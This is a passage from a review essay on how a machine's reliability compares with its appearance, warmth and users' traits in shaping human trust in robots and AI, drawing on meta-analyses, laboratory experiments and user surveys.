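There are good reasons to doubt this figure, which rests on three effects from two studies. Stower and colleagues themselves report that one study found no consistent difference between a reliable and an unreliable robot, and that the other found that a robot lost credibility when its hint turned out to be wrong. Averaging these results should not produce a large gain. The pooled data may come from a different question in the same studies, or one of the effects may have the wrong sign.

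The studies were also far too small. Stower and colleagues calculated that a typical study had about an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the average size they found. For an 80% chance, a study of competency trust that compared separate groups would need 558 children in each group, but the average study had about 40 children in total. We cannot tell from these data whether performance matters more to children than appearance, or even whether it matters less to them than to adults.

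### Where performance ranks

How performance ranks in each meta-analysis depends on which studies and which other predictors the analysis includes. The table omits Zhou and colleagues because they studied only human likeness.

| Analysis | Estimate for performance | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Yu, all studies of AI | ρ = .24 | Last of five AI features, though only information quality has a lead close to significant; level with propensity to trust; ahead of age, gender and education |
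| Yu, experimental studies only | ρ = .15 | Behind transparency (.25) |
| Zhang and colleagues, all AI assistants | r = .43 | Third of seven, practically level with the top two; ahead of anthropomorphism (.28) |
| Zhang and colleagues, practical uses | r = .58 | Far ahead of anthropomorphism (.16) |
| Zhang and colleagues, uses for enjoyment | r = .29 | Slightly behind anthropomorphism (.35) |
| McKenna and colleagues, robots | g = 0.49 | First of four situations, but not significantly, and the comparisons were mostly of attributes |
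| Stower and colleagues, children and robots | d = 1.80 or 0.20 for mistakes, depending on the model | No ranking possible |

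## Experiments that change how reliable a machine is

In the standard experiment on performance, people work with a system whose error rate the researcher has set, then rate how much they trust it. The researcher randomly assigns each person to the more or the less reliable system, so the two groups should differ only by chance in age, temperament and other traits. A clear difference in their trust ratings therefore comes from the difference between the systems.

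Researchers usually either program the errors in advance or have a hidden person operate the machine. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of 52 studies, found that about half used each method and only a few examined unplanned failures. Most of the experiments took place indoors with one person at a time. These conditions make it fairly clear why trust changed, but a planned failure in a quiet room may be very different from a robot breaking down on a busy hospital ward.

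### Accuracy that people read about and accuracy they see

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran three experiments with 3,793 people in total. Participants read descriptions of 40 real speed dates and guessed whether one dater in each wanted to see the other again. After each guess, they saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Halfway through, a screen showed how many of the first 20 they and the model had each got right, but not which ones. Yin and colleagues measured trust with a ten-point rating, and reliance partly by how often people who disagreed with the model switched to its answer.

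One experiment with 1,994 people tested whether a model's stated accuracy affects trust. Everyone saw the same predictions, and the model was right on 80% of the first 20 dates. Some people read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others read nothing about its accuracy. These differences in stated accuracy accounted for 4.9% of the variation in trust before the feedback screen and 0.8% after it. For switching to the model's answer, the figures were 6.1% and 1.4%. People gave both trust ratings at the end, so they may have misremembered their early trust, but the effect on switching also shrank. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference, though the bonus was small.

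Another experiment, with 1,042 people, changed the accuracy that participants saw. The model got 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates right, and then made the same predictions for everyone in the second half. People who had seen higher accuracy trusted the model more in the second half, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. Yin and colleagues report *p*-values for this result but not its size. With three groups, the share of variation explained is

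1 − *p*^(2/*m*),

where *m* is the number of participants minus three. If about half the participants read each stated figure, *m* is about 518. Observed accuracy then accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust among people who had read 50%, and about 11% among those who had read 90%. Ross's figure for reliability was 14%, from a much narrower range of accuracy.

People also seemed to compare the model's performance with their own. In the experiment on stated accuracy, they agreed with the model more often after the feedback screen, even if they had read that it was 95% accurate and then learned that it was right only 80% of the time. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done as well as the model. This fits some older automation research, which found that people hand over a task when they trust the machine more than they trust themselves.

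Yin and colleagues also cite experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it predicted better than humans did. The dating model's mistakes did not put people off in the same way, perhaps partly because the feedback came as a total score. A score of 16 out of 20 looks good next to your own 12, but seeing a single mistake happen may make an algorithm look incompetent.

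### When the failures happen

Two robots with the same error rate can fail at different times. In Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, people drove a real robot through a slalom course and could either let it steer itself or share control with it. The robot became less reliable at steering itself at set points on the course, near the start in some runs and in the middle or near the end in others.

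Lewis, Sycara and Walker report in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that trust, measured by a questionnaire after the run, fell most when the period of low reliability came in the middle or at the end. Early failures may have lowered trust more than this result suggests, because people had time to get over them before answering the questionnaire.

Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, tracked trust during the run. The 28 participants pressed buttons to show when their trust rose or fell, and 16 of them also saw an indicator of the robot's confidence. Holly Yanco, one of the researchers, summarises the results in *Designing Robots for Humans*. She reports that early drops in reliability affected trust during the run differently from later ones, and that a survey afterwards can hide this difference.

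Suppose trust starts at 8 out of 10, drops to 4 when the robot fails, and then recovers by half a point a minute. In a ten-minute run, trust ends at 8 if the robot fails after two minutes and at 5 if it fails after eight. The late failure therefore looks much worse on a questionnaire given at the end. But trust averaged over the whole run is lower with the early failure (6.4) than with the late one (7.3), so the early failure would have more effect on an operator deciding from minute to minute whether to take over. Most of the studies in the 2011 meta-analysis would have missed this effect because they measured trust only once.

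Trust doesn't always recover. Manor, Parush and Erel, in *Trust Interplay* (2025), cite an experiment by Xu and Howard in which a robot's initial errors lowered trust in all later interactions. But Lewis and colleagues cite some evidence that only people's most recent experiences with automation affect their trust. The speed of recovery probably depends on the task and on how much good performance follows the failure, so an effect pooled from studies with different schedules of good and bad performance doesn't describe any one of them well.

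The confidence indicator made no difference to trust, but it helped people choose better when to take control, a benefit the researchers would have missed if they had measured only trust. It also gave people more work and led them to switch modes more often. Yanco advises showing such feedback only when the robot is failing.

The slalom experiment also produced a result that counts against performance as the leading influence on trust. A regression on features of the robot, the person and the situation showed that participants tied their trust more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance. They may have found it hard to tell the two apart. Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues analysed the same data in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* and found that people who heard more warnings about wrong turns before changing modes trusted the robot less (r = −.40) but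 let it steer itself more (r = .42). They suggest that people facing repeated failures could not distinguish the robot's mistakes from their own and settled for the easier way of driving.

### Which errors people notice

Two equally accurate alarms can give operators different reasons for distrust, depending on the kind of errors they make. Suppose a plant runs 1,000 checks for leaks, and a leak is present in 100 of them. Alarm A makes 50 errors, all false alarms, so it rings 150 times and is right two times in three. Alarm B also makes 50 errors, but all are misses, so it is right every time it rings, but there is a leak in about one in 19 of the checks where it stays silent. Both alarms are 95% accurate.

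Lewis and colleagues describe a theory by Meyer in which ignoring an alarm can be sensible. The operator weighs the chance that an alert is real, and the cost of an uncorrected fault, against the cost of intervening. If shutting down the plant costs more than two-thirds of what a leak costs, it makes sense to ignore alarm A, even when the operator understands its accuracy well.

The evidence for this division is mixed. Chancey and colleagues found that false alarms changed how people responded to alerts but not how they responded to silence. Lewis and colleagues describe a drone experiment in which neither kind of error had the predicted effect on how fast operators reacted. Instead, operators did worse on a monitoring task when there were more false alarms, and worse on a separate inspection task when there were more misses. In a similar study of ground vehicles, false alarms did more harm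 to people who thought they were good at controlling their attention, and misses did more harm to those who thought they were bad at it.

Trust also depends on the size and predictability of faults, which an error rate does not measure. In research on process control that Lewis and colleagues review, small faults barely affected trust, while large ones lowered it and it took longer to recover. Faults that varied in size reduced trust more than large constant ones. People who knew about a fault in advance did not necessarily lose trust, perhaps because they could plan around it.

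An error can also lower trust without worsening the result. In *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, a 2025 experiment, people picked up objects with help from a wearable robotic device. Average trust rose from 69% before they put it on to 86% after they first used it, then fell significantly when the researchers introduced errors in its grasp (p = .003). Yet people didn't drop significantly more objects or take significantly longer, because they usually corrected the device. Muir and Moray's operators also lost trust when they saw signs of incompetence that did not affect the whole plant.

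Manor and colleagues had 30 students solve 12 visual puzzles beside a robot resembling a desk lamp. The robot got all 12 right for ten students and only four right for another ten. For the rest, it looked at the puzzles without answering. The screen marked each answer right or wrong, which made the robot's errors very hard to miss. Afterwards the researchers asked the students whether they would trust the robot's solution to a difficult task.

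| The robot's performance | Would trust its solution | Would trust it to be there for them when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 correct | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| No answers | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 4 of 12 correct | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

On a questionnaire, differences between the groups accounted for about 29% of the variation in trust based on competence. The groups did not differ significantly in trust based on emotional closeness. The effect on competence-based trust is large, but the gap between 100% and 33% is also large, and each group had only ten students. The question about a difficult task also comes close to asking whether the robot is good at puzzles, which the students had just seen.

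Users usually get far less feedback than this. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes in a Sequential Binary Task* (2024), people had trouble noticing changes in the reliability of a simulated robot that sorted objects in virtual reality. Chance alone makes small differences hard to see. If a user watches 20 events from a 95% reliable alarm and 20 from a 90% reliable alarm, the better alarm will make fewer errors about 61% of the time, the same number 21% of the time and more errors 17% of the time. After 100 events from each, it will have made fewer errors nearly 90% of the time.

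Users of language models often have a harder time judging reliability, because a fluent wrong answer can look just like a right one. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies after a search in November 2025. Two were about ChatGPT, but neither varied how often it was wrong. Of the six, only Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) deliberately introduced errors into an AI's advice. Trust fell modestly, and people's use of the advice fell even less. The evidence about current AI is therefore thin, especially for AI agents, which may take many steps before anyone checks the result.

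### Following a robot that has failed

Two well-known experiments tested whether people would still follow a robot's instructions after it had made mistakes. *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) introduced participants to a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or faultily and then made unusual requests. Participants rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults did not seem to make much difference to whether they complied. Compliance depended more on the request itself, such as whether they could undo the result. According to *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017), more than half of the participants followed odd requests such as pouring orange juice over a plant.

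It is hard to know how much those participants were relying on the robot's judgement. They were guests in a researcher's house and may have poured the juice on the plant to be polite, or because the plant wasn't theirs. The experiment does show that trust ratings can fall without compliance falling too.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in an apparent emergency. The robot first led each participant to a room in a campus building, and it guided half of them badly, for example by taking a roundabout route. The researchers then set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke, and the robot offered to guide people out. All 26 participants followed it, including those who had just seen it fail. Lewis and colleagues report that some participants didn't rate the inefficient robot as a bad guide,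 and that those who did still followed it.

This is strong evidence that people may rely on a robot in an apparent emergency despite its recent poor performance, but we can learn little from it about how much performance matters in general. Everyone in both groups followed the robot, so the experiment could not detect a smaller effect of its failure. Even if 13 out of 13 people follow a faulty robot, up to about a quarter of people in general could plausibly refuse to, so a larger experiment might have found a real difference between the groups.

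We also cannot tell why people followed the robot just from the fact that they did. With smoke in the corridor and little time to think, someone may follow guidance without believing it is good. Participants may also have trusted the university not to put a dangerous robot in charge of an evacuation. And a robot that takes a poor route to a meeting room might still be able to lead people to an exit, so its earlier failure was not necessarily good evidence of how it would perform in the emergency.

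In the team's earlier simulations, people were less willing to follow a robot that had guided them badly, and Robinette had found that trust fell significantly after a single failure in a navigation task. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people may rely on a robot more when they feel in danger, or may shift responsibility to it. Both explanations are plausible, but the simulations differed from the building in more than danger. For instance, the robot was physically present in the building, and physical presence was associated with higher trust in the 2011 analysis. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that varied the danger while keeping the robot and the building the same.

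*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, a later overview by the researchers, describes the result as showing that evacuees tend to overtrust robots. "Over-reliance" is a better term than "overtrust" here, since people who thought poorly of the robot also followed it.

### How far apart the researcher sets the conditions

The main objection to ranking pooled effects follows from Pustejovsky's point that d depends on how far apart the conditions are. Suppose trust rises by 0.04 standard deviations for every percentage point of reliability. Comparing 95% with 80% reliability would then produce a d of 0.60, and comparing 95% with 90% would produce 0.20. The 2011 pooled effect for attributes was 0.47, so reliability would rank above attributes in the first comparison and well below them in the second, even though people respond to reliability the same way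 in both.

Yin and colleagues' results fit this. After people had seen the model get only 55% right, raising its stated accuracy from 60% to 90% had no significant effect on whether they followed it. In another experiment, raising it from 50% to 90% did have a significant effect. Yin and colleagues think the larger gap probably explains the difference, though the two experiments also used different participants and somewhat different predictions, which may also have contributed. Similarly, before any feedback, people told the model was 90% or 95% accurate mostly responded alike, and both groups followed it more than people told 60% or 70%.

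We can also estimate how quickly trust rises with the accuracy people see. The accuracy levels of 55%, 80% and 100% have a standard deviation of 18.4 points. If trust rises in a straight line, the 11% of its variation explained by accuracy implies a rise of √(0.11/0.89)/18.4, or about 0.019 standard deviations, per percentage point of accuracy. The table compares this with Ross's result and shows how large a difference in reliability would match the 0.47 for attributes.

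| Source of the estimate | Rise in trust per point of reliability | Difference needed for d = 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Ross, 95% against 75% | 0.05 | 9 points |
| The example above | 0.04 | 12 points |
| Yin and colleagues, stated accuracy 90% | 0.019 | 25 points |
| Yin and colleagues, stated accuracy 50% | 0.0125 | 38 points |

The estimates differ by a factor of four. Ross's participants saw three times as many recommendations before they rated their trust, which may have made the difference in accuracy clearer. The variation also means we can't tell from a small pooled effect alone whether people cared little about performance or researchers varied it little. Yu's average for performance in experiments, for example, is equivalent to a d of about 0.30, which could come from a difference of 6 points at Ross's rate or 24 points at the lowest rate in the table.

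A defender of the ranking can reply that experiments with large gaps in reliability are realistic because such gaps occur in use. This reply has some merit. Yin and colleagues built four models for the same dating data, and their accuracies ranged from 60% to 95%. They also point out that a model can do much worse in practice than in testing, because the new cases differ from those its developers used. A drop from 90% to 55% is 35 points, which is enough to outweigh the pooled effect of attributes at three of the four rates in the table.

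But the reply is more convincing for breakdowns and unfamiliar conditions than for ordinary design choices. A company with all four dating models would be unlikely to release the one that is right 60% of the time. It would choose between the models that are right 90% and 95% of the time, and even at Ross's rate those five points would raise trust by only 0.25 standard deviations. Improving an alarm from being right 70% of the time to 95% would raise trust by between 0.31 and 1.25 standard deviations.

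The straight line may underestimate how much trust rises over the last few percentage points of reliability. Going from 95% to 100% removes every error, and an operator who never has to check the alarm might trust it far more. But users would have to notice the difference, and about 36% of people who watch a 95% reliable alarm for 20 events will see no errors.

The reply also has to apply to attributes, because robots in use differ greatly in appearance, from a plain box on wheels to a machine with a face and a voice. The 0.47 for attributes depends on which of those differences researchers happened to test. A fair ranking would multiply each factor's effect by how much that factor varies among the machines people might choose between. The experiments described here measured how people respond to particular differences in reliability, but not how common those differences are.

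## Experiments that vary performance together with appearance, warmth or user traits

A factorial experiment varies two or more features of a machine at once, so researchers can compare their effects within one study instead of relying on averages from different studies. They randomly assign each participant to a combination of features, such as a reliable robot with a humanlike voice, and everyone does the same task and answers the same questions about trust. Ross's experiment with teammates described as robots or humans had this design.

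A factorial experiment can also reveal an interaction, which means that one feature changes the effect of another. Suppose a researcher gives the two plant alarms either a flat voice or a friendly one, and operators' trust averages as follows on a 100-point scale:

| | 70% accurate | 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Flat voice | 50 | 66 |
| Friendly voice | 62 | 68 |

On average, the extra accuracy adds 11 points to trust and the friendly voice adds 7, so performance ranks first. These separate averages don't show that the voice adds 12 points for the poor alarm and only 2 for the good one. With the friendly voice, operators trust the two alarms almost equally, which is dangerous because the poor one is wrong six times as often.

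The results still depend on how far apart the researcher sets the conditions, but many researchers also ask participants how competent, warm or humanlike the machine seemed. The answers show roughly how large each change looked to participants.

### Competence and human likeness

In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* (2021), Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues showed 155 people a one-minute video of Pepper, a humanoid service robot, playing a shell game. A person hid an object under one of three shells and shuffled them, and the robot guessed where it was. The robot was right in three rounds out of four in some videos and one out of four in others. The researchers also varied how humanlike the robot was. One version had a name, spoke and pointed at the shells, while the other had no name and displayed its answers on a tablet.

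Viewers rated their "anticipated trust", such as whether they would have faith in the robot's solution when unsure about a decision. They also rated its trustworthiness, using words such as "honest" and "unbiased". The effects are given here as d, which for two groups of about equal size is roughly 2√(F/N), where F is the test statistic and N is the number of participants. The effect of competence on anticipated trust was 0.81, compared with 0.08 for human likeness. For trustworthiness, the effect was 0.66 for competence and 0.28 for human likeness, which was not significant.

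But the change in competence was also easier to notice. The competence change shifted viewers' ratings of the robot's competence by a d of 1.07, while the name, voice and gestures shifted ratings of its human likeness by 0.57. Christoforakos and colleagues suggest that the change in human likeness may have been too weak, since the robot had the same body in every video.

Human likeness also made the robot seem more competent (d = 0.33), although both versions guessed equally well. This supports Hoff and Bashir's view that appearance can raise trust by making a machine seem more capable. Guessing better, however, did not make the robot seem more humanlike. Similarly, Manor and colleagues describe earlier research suggesting that a robot's emotional behaviour could affect trust in its competence, but in their own puzzle experiment the robot's competence did not affect people's emotional trust.

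### Competence and warmth

*Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleskiewicz, 2026) reports an experiment in which warmth had a much larger effect than competence. The experimenters gave 400 US residents ten tokens each, worth a penny apiece, and asked how many they wanted to send to another player. They tripled whatever a participant sent, and the other player decided how much to return. Participants read that this player was a human or an AI agent, had a skill rating of 1/10 or 10/10, and was either a "partner" who wanted what was best for the participant or an "opponent" who wanted what was best for itself.

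Participants sent an average of 6.31 tokens to warm players and 4.16 to cold ones, a d of about 0.65. The difference between skilled players (5.56) and unskilled ones (4.89) was smaller, with a d of about 0.21. Warmth mattered more for AI players (d of almost 0.9) than for human ones (about 0.45), although Samson and Zaleskiewicz had predicted that competence would matter more than warmth when the player was an AI. People sent the same amount to a warm AI as to a warm human, but less to a cold AI (3.47) than to a cold human (4.85).

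Participants noticed the difference in skill, which affected their ratings of competence more than the descriptions of warmth affected ratings of friendliness and trustworthiness. The table divides each effect on trust by the effect on the matching perception, to adjust roughly for how noticeable each change was.

| Experiment and measure of trust | Feature varied | Effect on trust (d) | Effect on the matching perception (d) | Ratio |
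|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell game, anticipated trust | Competence | 0.81 | 1.07 | 0.76 |
| | Human likeness | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Shell game, trustworthiness | Competence | 0.66 | 1.07 | 0.62 |
| | Human likeness | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Token game, tokens sent | Competence | 0.21 | 1.49 | 0.14 |
| | Warmth | 0.65 | 1.13 | 0.57 |

The ratios are valid only if each feature affects trust linearly and only through the matching perception. For the shell game, we must also assume that people trusted the humanlike version more, because an F statistic does not show the direction of an effect. Under these assumptions, competence keeps its lead over human likeness for anticipated trust but has little lead for trustworthiness. The ratio of 0.49 is also very uncertain, with plausible values from about zero to 1.0. In the token game, the adjustment widens warmth's lead.

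The token game favours warmth, though, because the amount a participant gets back depends on the other player's generosity, and handing back tokens takes no obvious skill. A skilled but selfish player would keep everything. Participants still sent more to skilled players, and the increase was similar whether the player was warm or cold, perhaps because a high rating made a good impression. We can therefore learn little from the game about the plant alarm, which cannot gain by misleading its operator. The game is a better model of a shopping assistant whose owner profits from expensive recommendations.

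The participants also read about the player's skill but never saw it perform. Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiments showed that stated accuracy can lose much of its influence once people get feedback. Stated warmth could lose influence in the same way if an "opponent" kept returning generous amounts, but each person in Samson and Zaleskiewicz's experiment played only one round.

Warmth is hard to vary without also varying performance. Christoforakos and colleagues tried to do so in another experiment, with 157 people, in which a robot advised a player in the shell game. The warm robot sympathised when the player lost and then gave correct advice. The cold robot belittled the player, gave misleading advice and celebrated when the player lost. People trusted the warm robot more on both measures. The researchers made both robots appear to know the right answer, so they considered the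 robots to differ in intention, not competence. But the player could rely on only one robot's advice, so part of the effect may have come from what most researchers would call reliability.

### Whether human likeness softens the effect of errors

*Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) describes three experiments in which participants took advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Participants' trust held up better when the adviser was more humanlike, especially when they had more reason to be uncertain. When the advisers also tried to repair trust in a humanlike way, these differences largely disappeared, so the advisers' behaviour could make up for a less humanlike appearance.

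A replication gave weaker support. In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, 60 participants guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The helpers' accuracy fell from 100% to 67.5%, then 50%, and finally zero. Trust fell at different rates for different helpers, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient. A strong protective effect of appearance should have appeared in the 67.5% and 50% stages, though the final stage may have been too severe a test, since appearance is unlikely to preserve trust in a helper that is always wrong.

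Even if human likeness protects trust, it may not help people use a machine well. An operator who keeps trusting an alarm as its accuracy falls will follow more false alarms. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* compared automation pictured as a realistic humanoid robot with automation pictured as a camera eye. The researchers expected people to find the humanoid more trustworthy but to be no better at deciding when to use it, because its appearance gave no information about its reliability. As the title indicates, the humanlike appearance did not help people match their trust to the automation's reliability.

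A robot's manner could provide such information. In a virtual-reality experiment, van den Brule (2010), in *A Shaky Foundation for Trust*, tested a robot that sometimes trembled, suggesting uncertainty. In each of 60 rounds, the participant and the robot each made an arm gesture shown on a card, and whether the gestures matched determined which of them should take the card. The robot made no mistakes in the first ten rounds, and after that it was set to be right either 90% or 70% of the time. One version always moved smoothly, and the other trembled in 30% of rounds. Afterwards the participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

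| | 70% correct | 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth movement | 4.29 | 5.24 |
| Shaky movement | 4.97 | 4.82 |

The thesis prints the last figure as 4.28, but this is almost certainly 4.82 with two digits swapped. Unlike 4.28, 4.82 fits the reported size of the interaction and the marginally significant difference between the two reliable robots.

Performance had an average effect on trust of about 0.63, and smooth movement had almost none (about −0.2). Better performance raised trust by about 1.6 standard deviations among people with the smooth robot but made no clear difference among those with the shaky one, so the averages describe neither robot well. Perhaps people who saw the robot tremble expected errors and so forgave them, while a smooth robot that kept making mistakes may have seemed overconfident.

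This result comes from van den Brule's analysis of only 49 people, or about 12 per group. The effect of performance differed between the two movement styles by about 1.9 standard deviations, with an interval from roughly 0.7 to 3.0. Small experiments that find a significant interaction tend to exaggerate it, because only a large estimate can reach significance. Later experiments by van den Brule and colleagues, described in *Human-Robot Trust* (2013), also cast doubt on the importance of movement style, because smooth movement affected trust when people watched videos but not when they worked with the robot in virtual reality.

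One explanation is that a robot's style affects trust at first, but the effect fades as people see how well the robot works. *Human-Robot Trust* tested this with shorter and longer versions of a task in which a person and a virtual robot picked brown balls off a conveyor belt. In both versions, trust did not differ significantly between robots that moved smoothly and robots that trembled. The experiment therefore doesn't support this explanation, though it may still be right.

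Most factorial experiments are too small to show whether appearance, warmth or user traits change the effect of performance. Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size, because each of the two effects being compared comes from only half the sample. With 155 participants, Christoforakos and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if human likeness changed the effect of competence by about 0.9 standard deviations. They found no significant interaction, but they could easily have missed a smaller one.

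Viewers' perceptions of the robot's competence and human likeness did interact slightly. Among viewers who gave the robot the lowest rating for human likeness, each extra point of perceived competence went with about 0.47 more points of trustworthiness. Among those who gave it the highest rating, the figure was about 0.23. This is consistent with human likeness making competence matter less, but the result was only just significant (p = .047) and came from an exploratory analysis. People who found the robot more humanlike may also have differed in other ways.

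### Displayed and perceived capabilities in AI assistants

In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether displaying a system's capabilities affects trust when the system performs no better. In July 2026 they showed 270 American Reddit users a discussion of COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant beside it. The assistant either only summarised the post or also tagged its topics and checked its facts. The researchers also varied whether it gave a reason for its output. They had checked all the output for accuracy beforehand, so no group had a less accurate assistant.

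Participants noticed the extra functions, but neither the functions nor the reasons had a statistically significant effect on trust after correction for testing 12 effects. Trust in the assistant's ability was about 0.22 standard deviations higher with the extra functions, and trust in its benevolence was about 0.29 higher with reasons. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.24, so these differences could be modest real effects or chance. Both are much smaller than the effect of competence in the shell game, perhaps because three functions are weaker evidence of competence than seeing a robot win.

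Mao and colleagues measured perceived intelligence and human likeness but did not manipulate either directly. The table shows how each was associated with trust when the other was held constant.

| Aspect of trust | Perceived intelligence | Perceived human likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | .65 | .02 |
| Integrity | .49 | .07 |
| Benevolence | .36 | .34 |

Perceived intelligence is a much stronger predictor of ability and integrity, but the two predictors are about equally strong for benevolence. The ranking could therefore depend on which items a trust questionnaire contains. The .65 is probably too high, because the intelligence and ability scales both measure competence and people answered them in the same survey.

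Few studies of recent AI systems directly test performance against human likeness. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 papers published between January 2023 and June 2025. Twenty examined explanations, five human likeness, two errors and only one competence. The review's search focused on interaction design, so it probably missed some experiments on accuracy. Even so, recent design research seems to have focused far more on AI systems' explanations than on their accuracy.

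The results for human likeness were mixed. In one experiment, a mismatch between an agent's voice and its appearance did not affect trusting behaviour. In another, humanlike explanations produced no more trust than other explanations. In a third, describing an adviser as more human affected whether people took its advice, but only after the researchers controlled for its perceived competence. This result is hard to interpret because the description may itself have changed how competent the adviser seemed. However, in a study of people who already used virtual assistants, those who saw their assistant as more humanlike trusted its integrity more. Human likeness may take time to have an effect, or people may come to see an assistant as humanlike because they trust it.

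### Users' traits alongside reliability

Researchers can randomly assign people to more or less reliable systems, but they can only measure traits such as personality and experience with robots. They can then compare how much of the variation in trust each factor accounts for. In Ross's experiment, reliability accounted for far more than any of the traits she measured.

The shell-game experiment gives a more complicated picture. Competence accounted for about 15% of the variation in anticipated trust and 10% of the variation in trustworthiness. The correlations with users' characteristics were:

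| Characteristic of the viewer | Anticipated trust (r) | Trustworthiness (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude towards robots | .16 | .34 |
| Self-rated knowledge of robots | .16 | .15 |
| Tendency to see human qualities in machines | .15 | .14 |
| Self-rated knowledge of technology | .09 | .15 |
| Age | .09 | −.06 |

Attitude towards robots accounted for about 3% of the variation in anticipated trust but 12% of the variation in trustworthiness, slightly more than competence did. Viewers reported their attitudes after the video, so the robot's performance might have influenced those attitudes, although they did not differ significantly between the groups. People who like robots may also be more willing to call one "good" or "honest" without being much more willing to depend on it. None of the other characteristics accounted for more than about 3% of the variation in either measure.

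Users' traits can also affect whether they notice what a machine can do. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, the extra functions had a stronger effect on perceived versatility among people who scored higher on a test of AI knowledge. Knowledge did not detectably change how strongly perceived intelligence or human likeness was associated with trust. This exploratory finding suggests that experts and beginners may trust a system differently because they perceive its capabilities differently.

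If people learn from experience, traits should predict trust better before use than after it. Elias and Galvez Trigo measured trust in a mobile robot before and after people worked with it on a farming task. Trust rose overall, and it rose more among people with no previous experience with robots. If these people also started with less trust, the gap between beginners and experienced users narrowed, as expected. However, experienced users may have started closer to the top of the scale, which would have limited how much their trust could rise. The study also compared people with different amounts of experience, not robots with different levels of reliability.

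The evidence that user traits matter less after use is suggestive at best, and comparing separate experiments doesn't help much. A favourable attitude to robots correlated .16 with anticipated trust after viewers had watched four rounds of the shell game, and a favourable attitude to everyday automation correlated .18 with trust after Ross's participants had completed 60 rounds of their search task. This comparison gives no sign that attitudes matter less with experience, but the tasks and questionnaires were different. A proper test would measure the trait first, and trust both before and after use. If the correlation between the trait and trust fell from .30 to .15, and people's early and late trust correlated .50, the researchers would need about 320 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

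### When performance leads

The direct comparisons support putting performance ahead of appearance when people need a machine to get answers right and can see whether it does, but not ahead of warmth when the machine might work against its user. Samson and Zaleskiewicz describe other experiments that fit this pattern. People solving a chess puzzle in a team trusted skilled teammates more than unskilled ones, whether human or AI. In a game where players could help or exploit each other, people preferred AI agents trained to be cooperative. They also preferred agents that seemed incompetent to ones that seemed competent, possibly because the selfish agents looked more skilful.

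The results may also depend on whether researchers measure opinions or behaviour. Christoforakos and colleagues describe an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which human likeness raised people's reported trust in a computer adviser, but the quality of its advice seemed to matter more for their behaviour. If so, giving a poor adviser a face could improve a company's survey results without persuading many more people to follow its advice. The token game shows that warmth can also affect behaviour, at least when people have no record of performance to judge by.

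Machines also differ in whether their users look for warmth or competence. Abramson and colleagues review a chatbot experiment in which warmth produced more trust than competence when the chatbot was humanlike, but less when it was machine-like. Averaging the results for both kinds of chatbot could hide this difference and make warmth and competence look equally important.

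## Surveys and deployed systems

Surveys can reach people who have used an AI system for months, experience that an hour in a laboratory can't reproduce. Respondents usually rate how accurate or capable the system seems and how much they trust it in a single questionnaire. Nobody checks how often the system was right, so these surveys measure perceived ability, not actual performance. The pooled correlation between the two ratings is .70 in the largest meta-analysis of trust in AI.

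### Recent surveys of generative AI

Gong and Gong (2026), in *Research on factors affecting trust formation of generative AI agents*, surveyed 312 people in China who write software with AI but are not professional programmers. They found one of the strongest recent links between performance and trust. Perceived reliability predicted trust with a standardised coefficient of .716, so people who rated reliability one standard deviation higher tended to rate trust about 0.72 standard deviations higher. Users' confidence in their own expertise correlated only weakly with trust (−.14).

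However, Gong and Gong assumed that three other perceptions they measured affected trust only through perceived reliability: whether the agent explained itself, followed the user's intentions and left the user in control. If all four perceptions instead predict trust directly, the published correlations imply weights of about .42 for following intentions, .29 for explanations, .27 for reliability and .26 for control. The difference between .42 and .27 has an interval from about −.02 to .32, so the order is uncertain, but the estimates no longer put reliability first. An agent that ignores the user's instructions has arguably done the task badly, though, and if following intentions counts as performance, performance still has the largest weight.

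Human likeness did at least as well as competence in a survey about health information. Zhu and Ding (2026), in *Why do I use generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) to seek health information?*, questioned 420 people in China in December 2025. Perceived human likeness had a coefficient of .393 and perceived competence .314, a difference of .08 with an interval from about −.07 to .22. Convenience was weaker. (The paper gives its coefficient as .127, but the other figures imply .172, so two digits have probably changed places.)

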